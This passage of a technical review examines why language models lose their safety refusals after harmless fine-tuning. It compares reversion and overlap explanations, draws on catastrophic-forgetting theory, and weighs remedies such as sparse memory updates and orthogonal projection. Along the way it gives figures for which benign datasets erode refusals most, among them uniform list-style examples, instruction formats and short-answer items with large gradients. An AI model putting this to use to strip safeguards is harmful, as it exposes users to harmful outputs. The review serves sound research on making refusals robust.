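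The word "force" suggests more than the equation contains. The rebound force is one of the two terms in the ordinary training error, the one that subtracts what the model currently produces. If the training data matched the model's outputs exactly, the two terms would cancel and the model would not change. The formula does not include the pretrained model. With one refusal opening and ten others, the rebound force is zero at a refusal rate of 9%, whatever the model did before safety training.

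For longer responses and different prompts, both forces also depend on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one input affects another. This theory is therefore closer to the overlap account than to elasticity. It assumes that the relative strengths of these influences stay roughly stable, and it covers training on written examples, not reinforcement learning.

### Three stages of training

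Huang and colleagues tested these ideas on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, after a short warm-up on Alpaca. They left Qwen out of the safety tests because its base version already contained some safety training. Each main experiment had three stages, with 8,192 examples per stage:

1. In the forward stage, the model learned a behaviour, such as giving safe answers to harmful requests.
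2. In the reverse stage, it trained on opposite examples, such as unsafe answers.
3. In the re-exposure stage, it trained on the first kind of example again.

In the reverse stage, safety quickly fell back to its original level, however long the forward stage had lasted. In the other direction, models that had learned to give harmful advice stopped doing so within a few steps of training on good advice. Both results fit a return to an earlier state, but again the new data directly taught the opposite behaviour.

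In one experiment, Huang and colleagues used harmless data for the reversal. They taught models to refuse with four sets of responses, from a single fixed sentence to refusals in ten different styles, and then trained them on Alpaca. Models with narrower refusals lost safety faster, even when compared at the same safety rate. This supports the prediction about narrowness. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning generally returns a model towards its earlier behaviour, because the warm-up that shaped the earlier state had also used Alpaca.

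The re-exposure stage gives better evidence about what survives. For each model, Huang and colleagues picked the point in the reverse stage at which its score matched the original one, to within half a percentage point for safety and sentiment and three points for harmful advice. From these matched starting points, models with a longer forward stage relearned the behaviour faster. They call this *rehearsal priming*, and it is a form of savings. Unlike the studies of recovery from a few safety examples, this experiment compared models that differed in how much they had learned before.

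They also measured how probable the forward-stage data remained at these matched points. The table gives the average log-probability per token for the first of three runs with Gemma, where values closer to zero mean more probable text:

| Forward-stage data | 0 steps | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.376 | −1.152 | −1.103 | −1.064 | −1.041 |
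| Harmful advice | −2.318 | −2.080 | −2.111 | −1.925 | −2.131 |
| Positive film reviews | −3.000 | −2.893 | −2.885 | −2.881 | −2.874 |
| Negative film reviews | −3.038 | −2.921 | −2.915 | −2.910 | −2.903 |

For safe answers, this raises the typical probability of a token from about 25% to 35%. The model's safety score had returned to its original level, but its output probabilities had not. A pull towards the pretrained state cannot by itself explain that difference. Some of what remained may be the wording of the safe answers, because they all came from one other model and the re-exposure stage used them again.

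### Spontaneous recovery in human memory

Psychologists call a similar effect *spontaneous recovery*. Someone learns one response to a cue, and learning a second response to the same cue then suppresses the first. After a delay, the first response partly returns without practice. Palit and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Postman, Stark and Fraser as evidence that suppressed associations return once the interference stops.

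For language models this is only an analogy. A trained model's weights do not change while it is unused, so a delay cannot restore earlier behaviour. The nearest equivalent is recovery during further training on something else. Palit and colleagues trace this effect to studies of small networks in the 1980s and 1990s.

Their own experiments suggest that such a recovery need not favour what a network learned first. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented facts, A and B, at the same time. The answers to A came from one half of the possible answers, and the answers to B came from the other half. They then taught it new facts whose answers came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed and then partly recovered, while recall of B declined only slowly. Since the transformer had learned A and B together, the difference came from the new data and not from the order of learning.

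Human memory may be a poor guide to how language models forget. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), which tested retrieval rather than fine-tuning, found that earlier material disrupted recall of later material more than the reverse in all 39 models. Studies of people who learn word pairs typically find the opposite.

### The reversion direction

Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, propose that long early training creates a dominant pattern of behaviour, and that safety training moves the model only a short way from it. To look for a return to this pattern inside the model, they defined a *reversion direction* that points towards a stand-in for the earlier state, and measured how closely the change in the model's activations followed this direction during harmless fine-tuning.

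In their main experiment, the cosine between the two was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. Blocking movement along the direction reduced the share of harmful responses from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task. The researchers conclude that the direction helps cause the early loss of safety in their setup. They do not claim that it is the only safety direction or that they observed the dominant pattern itself.

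Every measured cosine exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions that percentile is only about 0.04. Changes in a real model's activations concentrate in a few directions, and many directions unrelated to the model's history could therefore pass the same test. A stricter test would compare against directions along which the model's activations vary a lot for other reasons.

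The blocking experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the outcome. But blocking took the final cosine from 0.65 to −0.21 rather than to zero, so the model moved somewhat in the opposite direction, which may account for part of the gain in safety. Also, if the direction separates a model that refuses from one that does not, blocking it should protect refusals whatever pushes the model that way. Zhu and colleagues got a similar benefit from a direction defined by refusals, without reference to the model's history.

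### Return or general sensitivity

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, compared fine-tuned models with both the pretrained and the aligned versions. They trained two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, chosen for their large gradients, for gradients of moderate size, or at random. They measured distance as the KL divergence between output probabilities, and safety as the success rate of harmful requests, which was 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama before fine-tuning:

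| Model | Examples | Distance from pretrained | Distance from aligned | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

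In both models, the fine-tunes that ended up closest to the pretrained version were the least safe, as the reversion view predicts. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the examples. The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, to which a chat model tends to respond at length. Learning to answer briefly might bring a model's outputs closer to the pretrained version's even if fine-tuning has no general tendency to do so.

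The evidence from the weights is weaker. Bach and colleagues compared each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones, using only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in each part of the network. The average cosine in one part of Qwen's last layer was 0.276 for large gradients and 0.244 for moderate ones, but it was about zero in the middle layers. Also, because gradient descent moves weights against the gradient, a positive cosine supports reversion only if the researchers had already reversed the sign.

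*AsFT*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, provides evidence against this view. It defines an alignment direction as the difference between the weights of aligned and unaligned models, and finds that weight changes at right angles to this direction rapidly damage safety. If models lost refusals mainly by moving back along the alignment direction, these changes should do less harm. General sensitivity explains this finding more easily. It also better fits the results of Ponkshe and colleagues, who found that the directions that most affected safety also strongly affected useful learning.

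A direction shared by many fine-tunes could therefore have several causes. The model may be returning to an earlier state, some directions may have large effects whatever the task, or the new datasets may have something in common, such as answers that always comply. To help separate these causes, researchers could train a model to refuse first and to comply only later, then fine-tune it on text that contains neither requests nor answers. If fine-tuning returns a model towards its earlier behaviour, this model should start refusing again.

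### Changing what a model can return to

Another test is to change the pretraining. If fine-tuned models fall back on their pretrained behaviour, safer pretraining should leave them safer after fine-tuning. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) found a large effect of this kind. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded when harmful text had been marked with a special tag during pretraining, compared with about 30% when the tags appeared only in later instruction tuning.

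However, the amount of safe text did not determine how safe a model was. In the same study, training only on the safest text raised the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral explanations lowered it to 20.0%. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, likewise found that safe text alone produced the least safe base models. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights and introduced similar additions from the start, after 20% of the text or after 60%. With ordinary text generation, the two later starts produced the safest base models, even though they included less of this material than the earliest start, which a simple data-volume argument would favour.

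These studies change the earlier behaviour a model can return to, but they also teach refusals with far more varied examples than usual, which could make the refusals sturdier for other reasons. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports almost no harmful compliance after benign fine-tuning of a model that had learned to reflect on safety in pretraining, but the researchers also mixed in about 30 of the model's earlier fine-tuning examples, a form of rehearsal.

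*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) comes closer to separating the two explanations. It trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with ordinary pretraining to imitate one with safety pretraining. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the imitator kept more of its safety than a copy with standard safety training, even though it had no safer earlier state to return to. The way a model learns to refuse evidently can help its refusals survive fine-tuning, even when its pretraining stays the same.

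## Whether more similar training data does more damage

If overlap causes the loss of refusals, the damage should depend on how closely the new training data resembles what the model learned before. But two sets of training data can resemble each other in several ways, with different effects. Their inputs may be similar, as when two requests use nearly the same words. The outputs they require may be similar, as when both requests call for a refusal. The network's internal representations of two inputs may also be similar, depending on what it learned earlier.

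### Similar inputs and similar outputs

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, separated the first two kinds with a linear network simple enough to solve exactly. A few hidden factors generate each task. One matrix turns the factors into the network's inputs, and another turns them into the outputs it should give. The correlation between the two tasks' input matrices is ρ<sub>a</sub>, and the correlation between their output matrices is ρ<sub>b</sub>. If the network learns one task and then the other, its average error on the first task ends up at

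$$E_{\text{old}} = \rho_a^2\,(\rho_a^2 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + 1)$$

on a scale where an untrained network has an error of 1. The extreme cases are:

| | Same outputs | Unrelated outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Same inputs** | 0 | 2 |
| **Unrelated inputs** | 0 | 0 |

Forgetting is worst when the two tasks have similar inputs but different outputs, because the network then gives the second task's answers to the first task's questions. This is a larger error than giving no answer. If two unrelated outputs each have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2, while the squared distance from an output of zero to the right answer is 1. When the inputs are unrelated, the required outputs make no difference, provided the inputs have many more dimensions than there are hidden factors, because the two tasks then use almost orthogonal directions. Under the dot-product rule, forgetting requires both the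 overlap from similar inputs and the error from different outputs.

McCloskey and Cohen's addition facts were close to the worst case, since 1+4 and 2+4 share most of their active inputs but have different sums. Benign fine-tuning may also be close to the worst case. Safety training trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and the new data trains it to answer harmless ones, so the outputs differ. The damage should then depend on how similarly the model represents the two kinds of request.

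The formula also shows when moderately similar inputs do the most damage. If the outputs match exactly, the error is ρ<sub>a</sub>²(1 − ρ<sub>a</sub>)², which is zero for both unrelated and identical inputs and peaks at only 0.0625, halfway between them. Unless ρ<sub>b</sub> is above about 0.94, there is no such peak, and the error keeps rising as the inputs become more similar. With ρ<sub>b</sub> at 0.5, for example, the error is 0.19 when ρ<sub>a</sub> is 0.5 and 1 when the inputs are identical.

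### The peak at intermediate similarity

The best-known evidence for such a peak comes from image classifiers. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) at first got results that seemed to contradict each other, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Networks trained to tell two vehicles apart forgot less if the second task also used vehicles than if it used animals. But similarity increased forgetting when networks first learned two animal classes and two vehicle classes. Training these networks on two more animals harmed the original animal classes most.

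The researchers explain this by how the network represents images internally. A network trained only on vehicles has not learned to represent animals differently, so even an animal task overlaps with what it has learned. A network that has learned to distinguish animals from vehicles keeps their representations further apart, which protects one group when training changes the other. To test this, the researchers added a third category of "other" images to the first task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar pictures differently. This could reduce the forgetting. The similarity of two datasets therefore depends on both the data and the distinctions the network has already learned to make.

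Ramasesh and colleagues then varied similarity gradually by blending the two tasks. Each training example in the second stage combined an image *x* and its label *y* from both:

$$x = \lambda x_2 + (1-\lambda)x_1 \qquad y = \lambda y_2 + (1-\lambda)y_1$$

The network keeps training on its original data when the mixing parameter λ is 0, and trains only on the new task when λ is 1. Forgetting was greatest at values in between.

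However, the blend changes images and labels together. As λ approaches 0, the training data becomes the old task's data, which leaves little error to correct. The experiment therefore does not show that very similar inputs are safe when they require different outputs.

Another of their experiments changed only the representations. They trained a small network to tell cars from planes, then froze everything except its last layer and trained that layer to tell cats from horses. Before this second stage, they rotated the internal patterns for cats and horses away from those for cars and planes. The further they rotated them, the less the network forgot. When the patterns were at right angles, its answers about cars and planes stayed constant even though its last-layer weights changed a lot. This is clean causal evidence that overlap causes forgetting, but it mainly confirms the algebra, since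 the dot-product rule is exact when only the last layer is trained.

#### When researchers measure forgetting

*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) found the same peak while controlling similarity precisely. In a *teacher-student* experiment, one network, the student, is trained to reproduce the outputs of a fixed network, the teacher. Here the student learned from one teacher and then from a second. Each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, so it had room for both. The researchers set how similar the features the student had to learn were by changing the angle between the teachers' input weights.

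Forgetting was greatest when the teachers were moderately similar. With orthogonal teachers, the student's error on the first task stayed level for a while and then rose somewhat. When the teachers had identical features, the error rose quickly and then partly fell back. The researchers suggest that a student can use separate hidden units for orthogonal teachers, and that partial similarity makes it harder to keep the units separate.

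In larger networks, Lee, Goldt and Saxe also varied the similarity of the *readouts*, the weights that turn features into outputs. The temporary peak of forgetting was lowest when the two tasks had orthogonal features and the same readouts, but in the long run the student forgot least when both the features and the readouts were identical. A test of refusals after a short fine-tune might therefore rank datasets differently from a test after a long one.

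Their student had separate output weights for each task, so learning new outputs could not directly overwrite the old ones. A language model produces refusals and helpful answers through the same output layer, so Hiratani's single-output network is the closer comparison. Ramasesh and colleagues found less forgetting when they trained the new output weights alone for a few epochs before training the whole network. Part of the damage had therefore come from attaching untrained weights, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do because it adds no new output layer.

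### How spare capacity changes the pattern

In *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024), the peak depends on how many more parameters a model has than it needs to fit its training data exactly. A model with just enough is at the *interpolation threshold*. In the study's linear model, the second task has the same labels as the first, but its inputs are randomly rotated within some of the dimensions. The share of dimensions rotated, α, measures how different the tasks are, and the share of directions the data leaves unused, β, measures spare capacity.

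Goldfarb and colleagues derived the worst-case average error on the first task after training on the second. With a great deal of spare capacity, it is α²(1 − α)², which is Hiratani's formula for matching outputs with 1 − α in place of the input similarity. At the interpolation threshold it is 2α. Their full formula also covers the cases in between. An error of 1 is what a model would get by always answering zero:

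| Difference between tasks (α) | No spare directions (β = 0) | Half spare (β = 0.5) | Nine tenths spare (β = 0.9) | Nearly all spare (β → 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |

Near the threshold, forgetting falls steadily as the tasks become more similar. Forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity only when the model's spare capacity is very large. Even with nine tenths of the directions unused, completely different tasks still cause the most forgetting.

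Geometry explains the change. Two random directions in a plane are about 45 degrees apart on average, so they overlap considerably. In a space with a million dimensions, they are almost exactly at right angles. Scrambling the inputs therefore removes the overlap in a large model but leaves much of it in a small one. Representations of different tasks can be almost orthogonal in one network and overlap heavily in another.

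The researchers saw a similar pattern in networks trained to classify handwritten digits. They made the second task by shuffling the pixels in a central square of each 28-pixel-wide image. In a network with 400 units per hidden layer, forgetting was greatest when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide. In a network with 20 units per hidden layer, the peak was less pronounced, and shuffling the whole image caused about as much forgetting as shuffling part of it.

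The right-hand column of the table can't be applied directly to a chat model, even though a chat model has far more weights than it needs to fit a few thousand examples. Labels never change in the model behind the table, whereas benign fine-tuning trains a chat model to answer where safety training taught it to refuse. Spare capacity can prevent interference between unrelated inputs, but not between similar inputs that need different outputs.

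Reinforcement learning offers little help here. In a master's thesis, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained a program to find short routes across a network of points, changed some of the links, trained it again and tested it on the original network. In 100 trials at each of three network sizes, the similarity between tasks had no statistically significant effect on forgetting. At the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was higher for very similar and very different tasks than for those in between, the reverse of the usual pattern, in which forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity. But there were few cases at those extremes, and the measure counted any change in route length as forgetting, even an improvement. The program also stored what it learned in a table rather than a neural network, so it had no internal representations that could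 overlap.

### Refusals that resemble the new data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, directly tested how similarity affects refusals. Most studies vary the fine-tuning data, but this one kept it fixed and varied the safety training that came before, so differences in the size or format of the fine-tuning data could not explain the results.

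They trained base models on 52,000 ordinary conversations and a set of harmful requests with responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which typically refused. For each new fine-tuning dataset, they ranked 7,774 of these request-response pairs by average similarity to it, then selected 1,000 or 5,000 that were the most similar, the least similar or randomly chosen. They measured similarity as the cosine between final-layer activations at the last token of the response, in a model without safety training.

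The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on the conversation summaries in SAMSum. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to unsafe responses, for models whose safety training included 5,000 examples. Each cell lists the results for the most similar, random and least similar examples, in that order:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
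| Llama 2 7B | 7.0 / 6.7 / 6.7 | 44.7 / 41.3 / 39.7 | 39.0 / 36.7 / 35.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.7 / 11.3 / 10.3 | 52.8 / 53.3 / 48.7 | 80.3 / 76.3 / 70.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.3 / 24.0 / 23.3 | 76.0 / 71.0 / 68.0 | 81.7 / 79.7 / 76.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.7 / 10.7 / 10.3 | 65.7 / 66.3 / 62.3 | 64.7 / 63.7 / 58.3 |

Models trained on the least similar refusals were safer than those trained on the most similar ones in all eight comparisons here, and in all eight with 1,000 examples. A result this consistent is unlikely to be chance, although most of the individual gaps are small. In Llama 2 7B they were between 3 and 7 percentage points. When the researchers also mixed other safety examples into the Alpaca data for this model, the gap grew to 10 points, with 27.7% of responses unsafe for the most similar refusals and 17.3% for the least similar.

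It is less clear that fine-tuning did more *damage* to the similar refusals. In three of the four models, the versions trained on similar refusals were already less safe before fine-tuning. When the starting rates are subtracted, the rise was larger for similar refusals in only 10 of the 16 comparisons, though this correction is rough because the starting rates are averages over several selections. Llama 2 7B is the best test because its versions started out almost equally safe. Its results support the overlap account in all four comparisons, but the differences are modest.

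Selecting for dissimilarity also helped less than using more data. In seven of eight comparisons, training on all 7,774 examples left a model safer than training on the 5,000 least similar ones. For instance, after fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama 2 7B gave unsafe responses to 32.3% of harmful requests if it had been trained on the full set and 39.7% if it had been trained on the subset. The full set includes the more similar refusals, so adding them did no harm overall.

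The measure mixes several kinds of similarity, because a model's activations at the last token of a response reflect the request, the response and its style. A refusal might score as similar to Alpaca because the requests are alike, or because both responses are long and formal. The most similar examples may also be less varied than a random selection, and Hsiung and colleagues suggest that refusals learned from a narrow range of examples are more fragile.

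They also examined how similar the fine-tuning examples were to each other. They sorted Alpaca into 20 groups by the model's representations and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a group that asked for lists, such as three tips for staying healthy. These harmless examples weakened the model's refusals more than the 100 that He and colleagues' method had selected for their resemblance to harmful data. Uniform examples may push the weights in the same direction at every step, while the effects of varied ones partly cancel out. If so, a dataset can severely weaken refusals without closely resembling harmful requests.

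### Instructions and tasks

The format of the new data also matters. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on seven datasets with definite right answers, including school mathematics, true-or-false questions and sentence completion. With the data in its usual format, the fine-tuned models still complied with none of the harmful instructions in the main test. On a second set of harmful questions, none of them complied with more than the original model's 19%.

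Eiras and colleagues contrast this with the damage Qi and colleagues reported after training on Alpaca and Dolly. The comparison is loose because Qi and colleagues used different requests and a different grader. But Cao and colleagues used the same tests throughout and found the same difference in newer models.

This fits the overlap account if a harmful request resembles an ordinary instruction more than it resembles a multiple-choice question. Harmful requests and Alpaca examples both usually ask for something in a sentence or two, and complying with either means writing a helpful reply. As further evidence, harmful compliance rose on most of the datasets when the researchers reworded the same task items as instructions with full-sentence answers. The facts and problems were the same, so the subject matter cannot explain the difference.

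However, rewording changes the answers as well as the questions. A one-letter answer gives the model a single token to learn from, while a full sentence gives it many, and all of them may strengthen a general tendency to comply. Eiras and colleagues did not compare how much each dataset changed the weights. Short answers are not always safe, as the large-gradient examples in Bach, Nguyen and colleagues' experiments showed. Some of the apparent effect of format may therefore come from the size of the update.

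Similarity can also protect refusals. Eiras and colleagues mixed refusals into the fine-tuning data and found that they worked better when reworded to match the data's format and style. This is compatible with the finding that similar refusals are more fragile, because overlap spreads the effect of whatever the model is currently learning. Training that teaches the model to answer is more likely to weaken earlier refusals if they resemble the fine-tuning data, but including similar refusals in that data teaches the model to refuse as well.

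### Testing for a peak in the loss of refusals

These studies do not test whether the loss of refusals peaks at intermediate similarity. One of the three selections Hsiung and colleagues compared was random, but it contains both similar and dissimilar refusals, so it does not represent intermediate similarity. The random selection gave the worst result in five of the eight Alpaca comparisons and in none of the SAMSum comparisons, but with about 300 test requests, most of these differences are too small to distinguish a peak from noise.

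The small-network results suggest that damage may not peak as similarity increases. Highly similar data did little damage there when its target outputs matched the old ones, but benign fine-tuning data never meets that condition because it contains no refusals. As its harmless requests become more similar to harmful ones, the data approaches the worst case in Hiratani's table, so the damage should keep rising. But if safety training has already taught the model to separate harmful requests from harmless look-alikes, training on the look-alikes might do less damage than training on requests the model never learned to set apart, as with the image classifiers that had learned an "other" category.

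A good experiment would vary similarity and keep everything else as constant as possible. Researchers could collect harmless requests at seven or more levels of similarity to harmful ones, ranging from cake recipes to the history of locks to close look-alikes. They would measure similarity in the model before fine-tuning, using activations at the end of the request and dot products of gradients, since the two measures can give different results. All the answers should comply, come from the same writer, and have the same length and layout. The model's initial error on the answers should also be about equal across levels. Otherwise, the look-alikes would produce larger updates because the model sometimes refuses them.

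The researchers would then fine-tune a copy of the model on data from each level of similarity and compare the copies after their weights had moved the same distance. They would need several runs per level, measurements of harmful compliance at many points during training, and a control behaviour unrelated to safety, such as answering in French when asked to. If overlap causes the loss of refusals, harmful compliance should rise with similarity and the control behaviour should not follow the same pattern. If fine-tuning mainly returns a model to its earlier behaviour, data from every level should do similar damage when the updates are equally large.

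## Whether sparse representations or orthogonal updates protect refusals

If overlap weakens refusals, reducing it should protect them. Researchers have tried three remedies that are easy to confuse. With *sparse activations*, only a few units respond to each input. With *orthogonal activations*, the patterns for two inputs have a dot product of zero. *Orthogonal weight updates* change the direction in which training moves the weights, rather than acting directly on the activations.

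A network can have sparse patterns, orthogonal patterns or orthogonal updates without having the other two. The patterns (0.9, 0, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0, 0.1) are sparse but almost parallel, because the same unit dominates both. The patterns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) are orthogonal but use every unit. In the toy network, the weight change (−1/3, −2/3, 1/3, 0) preserved the refusal of the harmful request even though the patterns for the two requests overlapped. By the dot-product rule, sparsity prevents interference only if it also makes the patterns orthogonal.

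### Sparse codes that made forgetting worse

Activation sharpening had worked on a dozen associations, but French (1994) got the opposite result on a larger problem in *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations*. A network with 16 input units, 10 hidden units and one output unit learned to identify the party of 50 members of the US Congress from their voting records. French then invented ten "maverick" members, who voted like Democrats on six key issues but called themselves Republicans, or the reverse, and trained the network on them alone. The mavericks resembled the original members but required the opposite answer, which is the worst case in Hiratani's analysis.

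The network forgot all 50 original associations, so French measured how long it took to relearn them. Networks with very sparse codes took significantly longer than networks trained by standard backpropagation. When French sharpened four of the ten hidden units, relearning took about as long as with standard backpropagation, so sharpening gave no advantage.

One of the two reasons French gave is that sparse activity allows too few distinct codes. In the smallest example, a network with two hidden units easily learns three associations when its activations are unrestricted, but cannot learn them when its only codes are (0, 1) and (1, 0).

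The other reason is that sparse codes concentrate the damage. After French sharpened two units, the average patterns for Democrats and Republicans overlapped little, because most units were inactive for both parties. The remaining overlap was in a very small number of active units. When training on the mavericks changed the weights of those units, few other active units could compensate.

This second reason fits the experiment better, since the network had only two parties to distinguish. It also reveals a weakness in French's overlap measure, which averages over all units, including inactive ones. Suppose one pattern has activations of 0.9 on units 1 and 2, another has 0.9 on units 1 and 3, and all other activations are zero. Their overlap is only 0.09, but their cosine is 0.5, so they are far from orthogonal. The voting result is therefore not evidence against the dot-product rule. French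 concluded that the separation of representations predicts forgetting better than low overlap does, but left the details for other work.

French also questioned Lewandowsky's finding that sharpening leaves generalization intact. Lewandowsky had looked at the overall level of output activation, but French argued that sharpening changes the pattern of that activation, so that a network distinguishes fewer kinds of new input.

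### Context biasing

French wanted hidden patterns that used many units and were still well separated. An earlier method, prototype biasing, needed a second network to learn a typical pattern for each output. *Context biasing* needs only a memory of the previous training example. After an ordinary training step, the method compares each hidden activation for the new example with the same unit's activation for the previous one, and pushes the two apart:

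$$A_{\text{new}} \leftarrow A_{\text{new}} + \alpha\beta\,(1 - A_{\text{new}}) \quad \text{if } A_{\text{new}} \ge A_{\text{previous}}$$

$$A_{\text{new}} \leftarrow (1 - \alpha\beta)\,A_{\text{new}} \quad \text{if } A_{\text{new}} < A_{\text{previous}}$$

Here α is the share of output bits on which the two examples' correct answers differ, and β is a constant, usually 0.2 or 0.5. As in sharpening, the adjusted activations then serve as targets for training the weights below them.

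The voting network has one output, so α is 1 if the two members belong to different parties and 0 otherwise. Suppose a Republican follows a Democrat, and two hidden units have activations of 0.6 and 0.4 for the Democrat and 0.7 and 0.3 for the Republican. With β at 0.2, the Republican's targets become 0.76 and 0.24. If both members were Democrats, the targets would stay at 0.7 and 0.3.

In 100 runs, context biasing produced patterns that used the whole hidden layer and differed clearly between parties. It cut relearning time by more than 50% compared with standard backpropagation. The networks also learned the original data somewhat faster, so part of the gain may reflect faster learning in general. French did not compare how fast the networks relearned the original data with how fast they learned an unfamiliar set.

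The modern counterpart would be to separate a model's representations of harmful and harmless requests before teaching it to refuse. Lu and colleagues did almost exactly this, but they tested whether models refused too much, not whether refusals survived later fine-tuning.

### Sparse features in dense activity

A transformer's activity is sparse in a different sense from French's codes. Many interpretability researchers think that a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, which they call *superposition*. In this view, each feature has its own direction, spread over many units. The directions are nearly orthogonal, so the features interfere little with each other as long as few are active at once.

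Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a cosine of −0.5. If training raises a readout's response to one feature by 1, it lowers the response to each of the others by 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the disturbance is far smaller. Superposition avoids French's shortage of codes, but all the features interfere with each other slightly.

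Sparse representations don't protect a refusal when the harmful request shares a feature with a harmless one. A request for malware and a request for a recipe may both activate a feature for "the user wants instructions", and training that strengthens compliance through this feature affects both. Updating only a few neurons still changes many features, because each neuron helps to represent many of them.

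### Training only a few memory slots

One way to make updates sparse is to build the sparsity into the model. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a *memory layer* of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the layer does four lookups. Each lookup finds the 32 slots whose keys best match the current activations, much as Kanerva's memory activates the locations nearest to an address, and adds up their values.

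Reading few slots was not enough. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that the new data used, the model still forgot catastrophically, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. They therefore ranked the slots by a formula from document search and trained only the top few hundred:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\text{reads of slot } i \text{ in this batch}}{\text{all reads in this batch}} \times \log\frac{|B| + 1}{\text{background batches that read slot } i \;+\; 1}$$

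The background *B* was 1,000 batches of ordinary web text. A slot that receives 1% of the reads in a batch and appears in 9 background batches scores 0.01 × log(1001/10) ≈ 0.046. A slot that receives 5% of the reads but appears in every background batch scores zero, so training does not update it.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score on that test fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned at least as much as the other two. When they chose which memory slots to update by reads alone, the model learned about as much but forgot more. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on which weights are updated as well as how many. The main comparison used a different optimizer for the sparse method, but the sparse method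 also forgot less when all the methods used the same one.

A later test was less impressive. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory layers to an existing chat model with half a billion weights and trained it on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They measured forgetting by TriviaQA accuracy and by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

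| Method | MedMCQA accuracy | Perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory beside the original layers | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| The same, with an adjustable memory strength | 37.8% | 13.1 | 22.3% |
| Sparse memory in place of the original layers | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

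The sparse methods in the table used a variant of the ranking formula. The sparse method that forgot least gained only about half as much as LoRA on the medical questions. LoRA might also have forgotten less if training had stopped at the same accuracy, but probably still more than the sparse method, because it lost 1.4 points on TriviaQA for each point it gained, compared with 0.2 for the sparse method. The researchers also did not separate the effect of sparse updates from the earlier stage that trained the new memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) likewise reports minimal forgetting in pretrained models with added memory, while full fine-tuning severely reduced their performance in mathematics.

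These three studies report results on facts, text prediction and reasoning, but none measured refusals, so they cannot show that sparse updates keep a model safe. The ranking formula might work against refusals. A model would seldom use the slots that help it decline harmful requests when processing ordinary web text, so the formula would treat those slots as free to change whenever the model used them on the new data. To protect refusals, the background text would probably have to include harmful requests with refusals.

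### Removing the harmful part of an update

The third remedy corrects the update itself. Let **g** be the gradient of the error on the new task, and **s** a direction in which movement would change refusals. *Orthogonal projection* subtracts the part of **g** that lies along **s**:

$$\mathbf{g}' = \mathbf{g} - \frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{s}}{\|\mathbf{s}\|^2}\,\mathbf{s}$$

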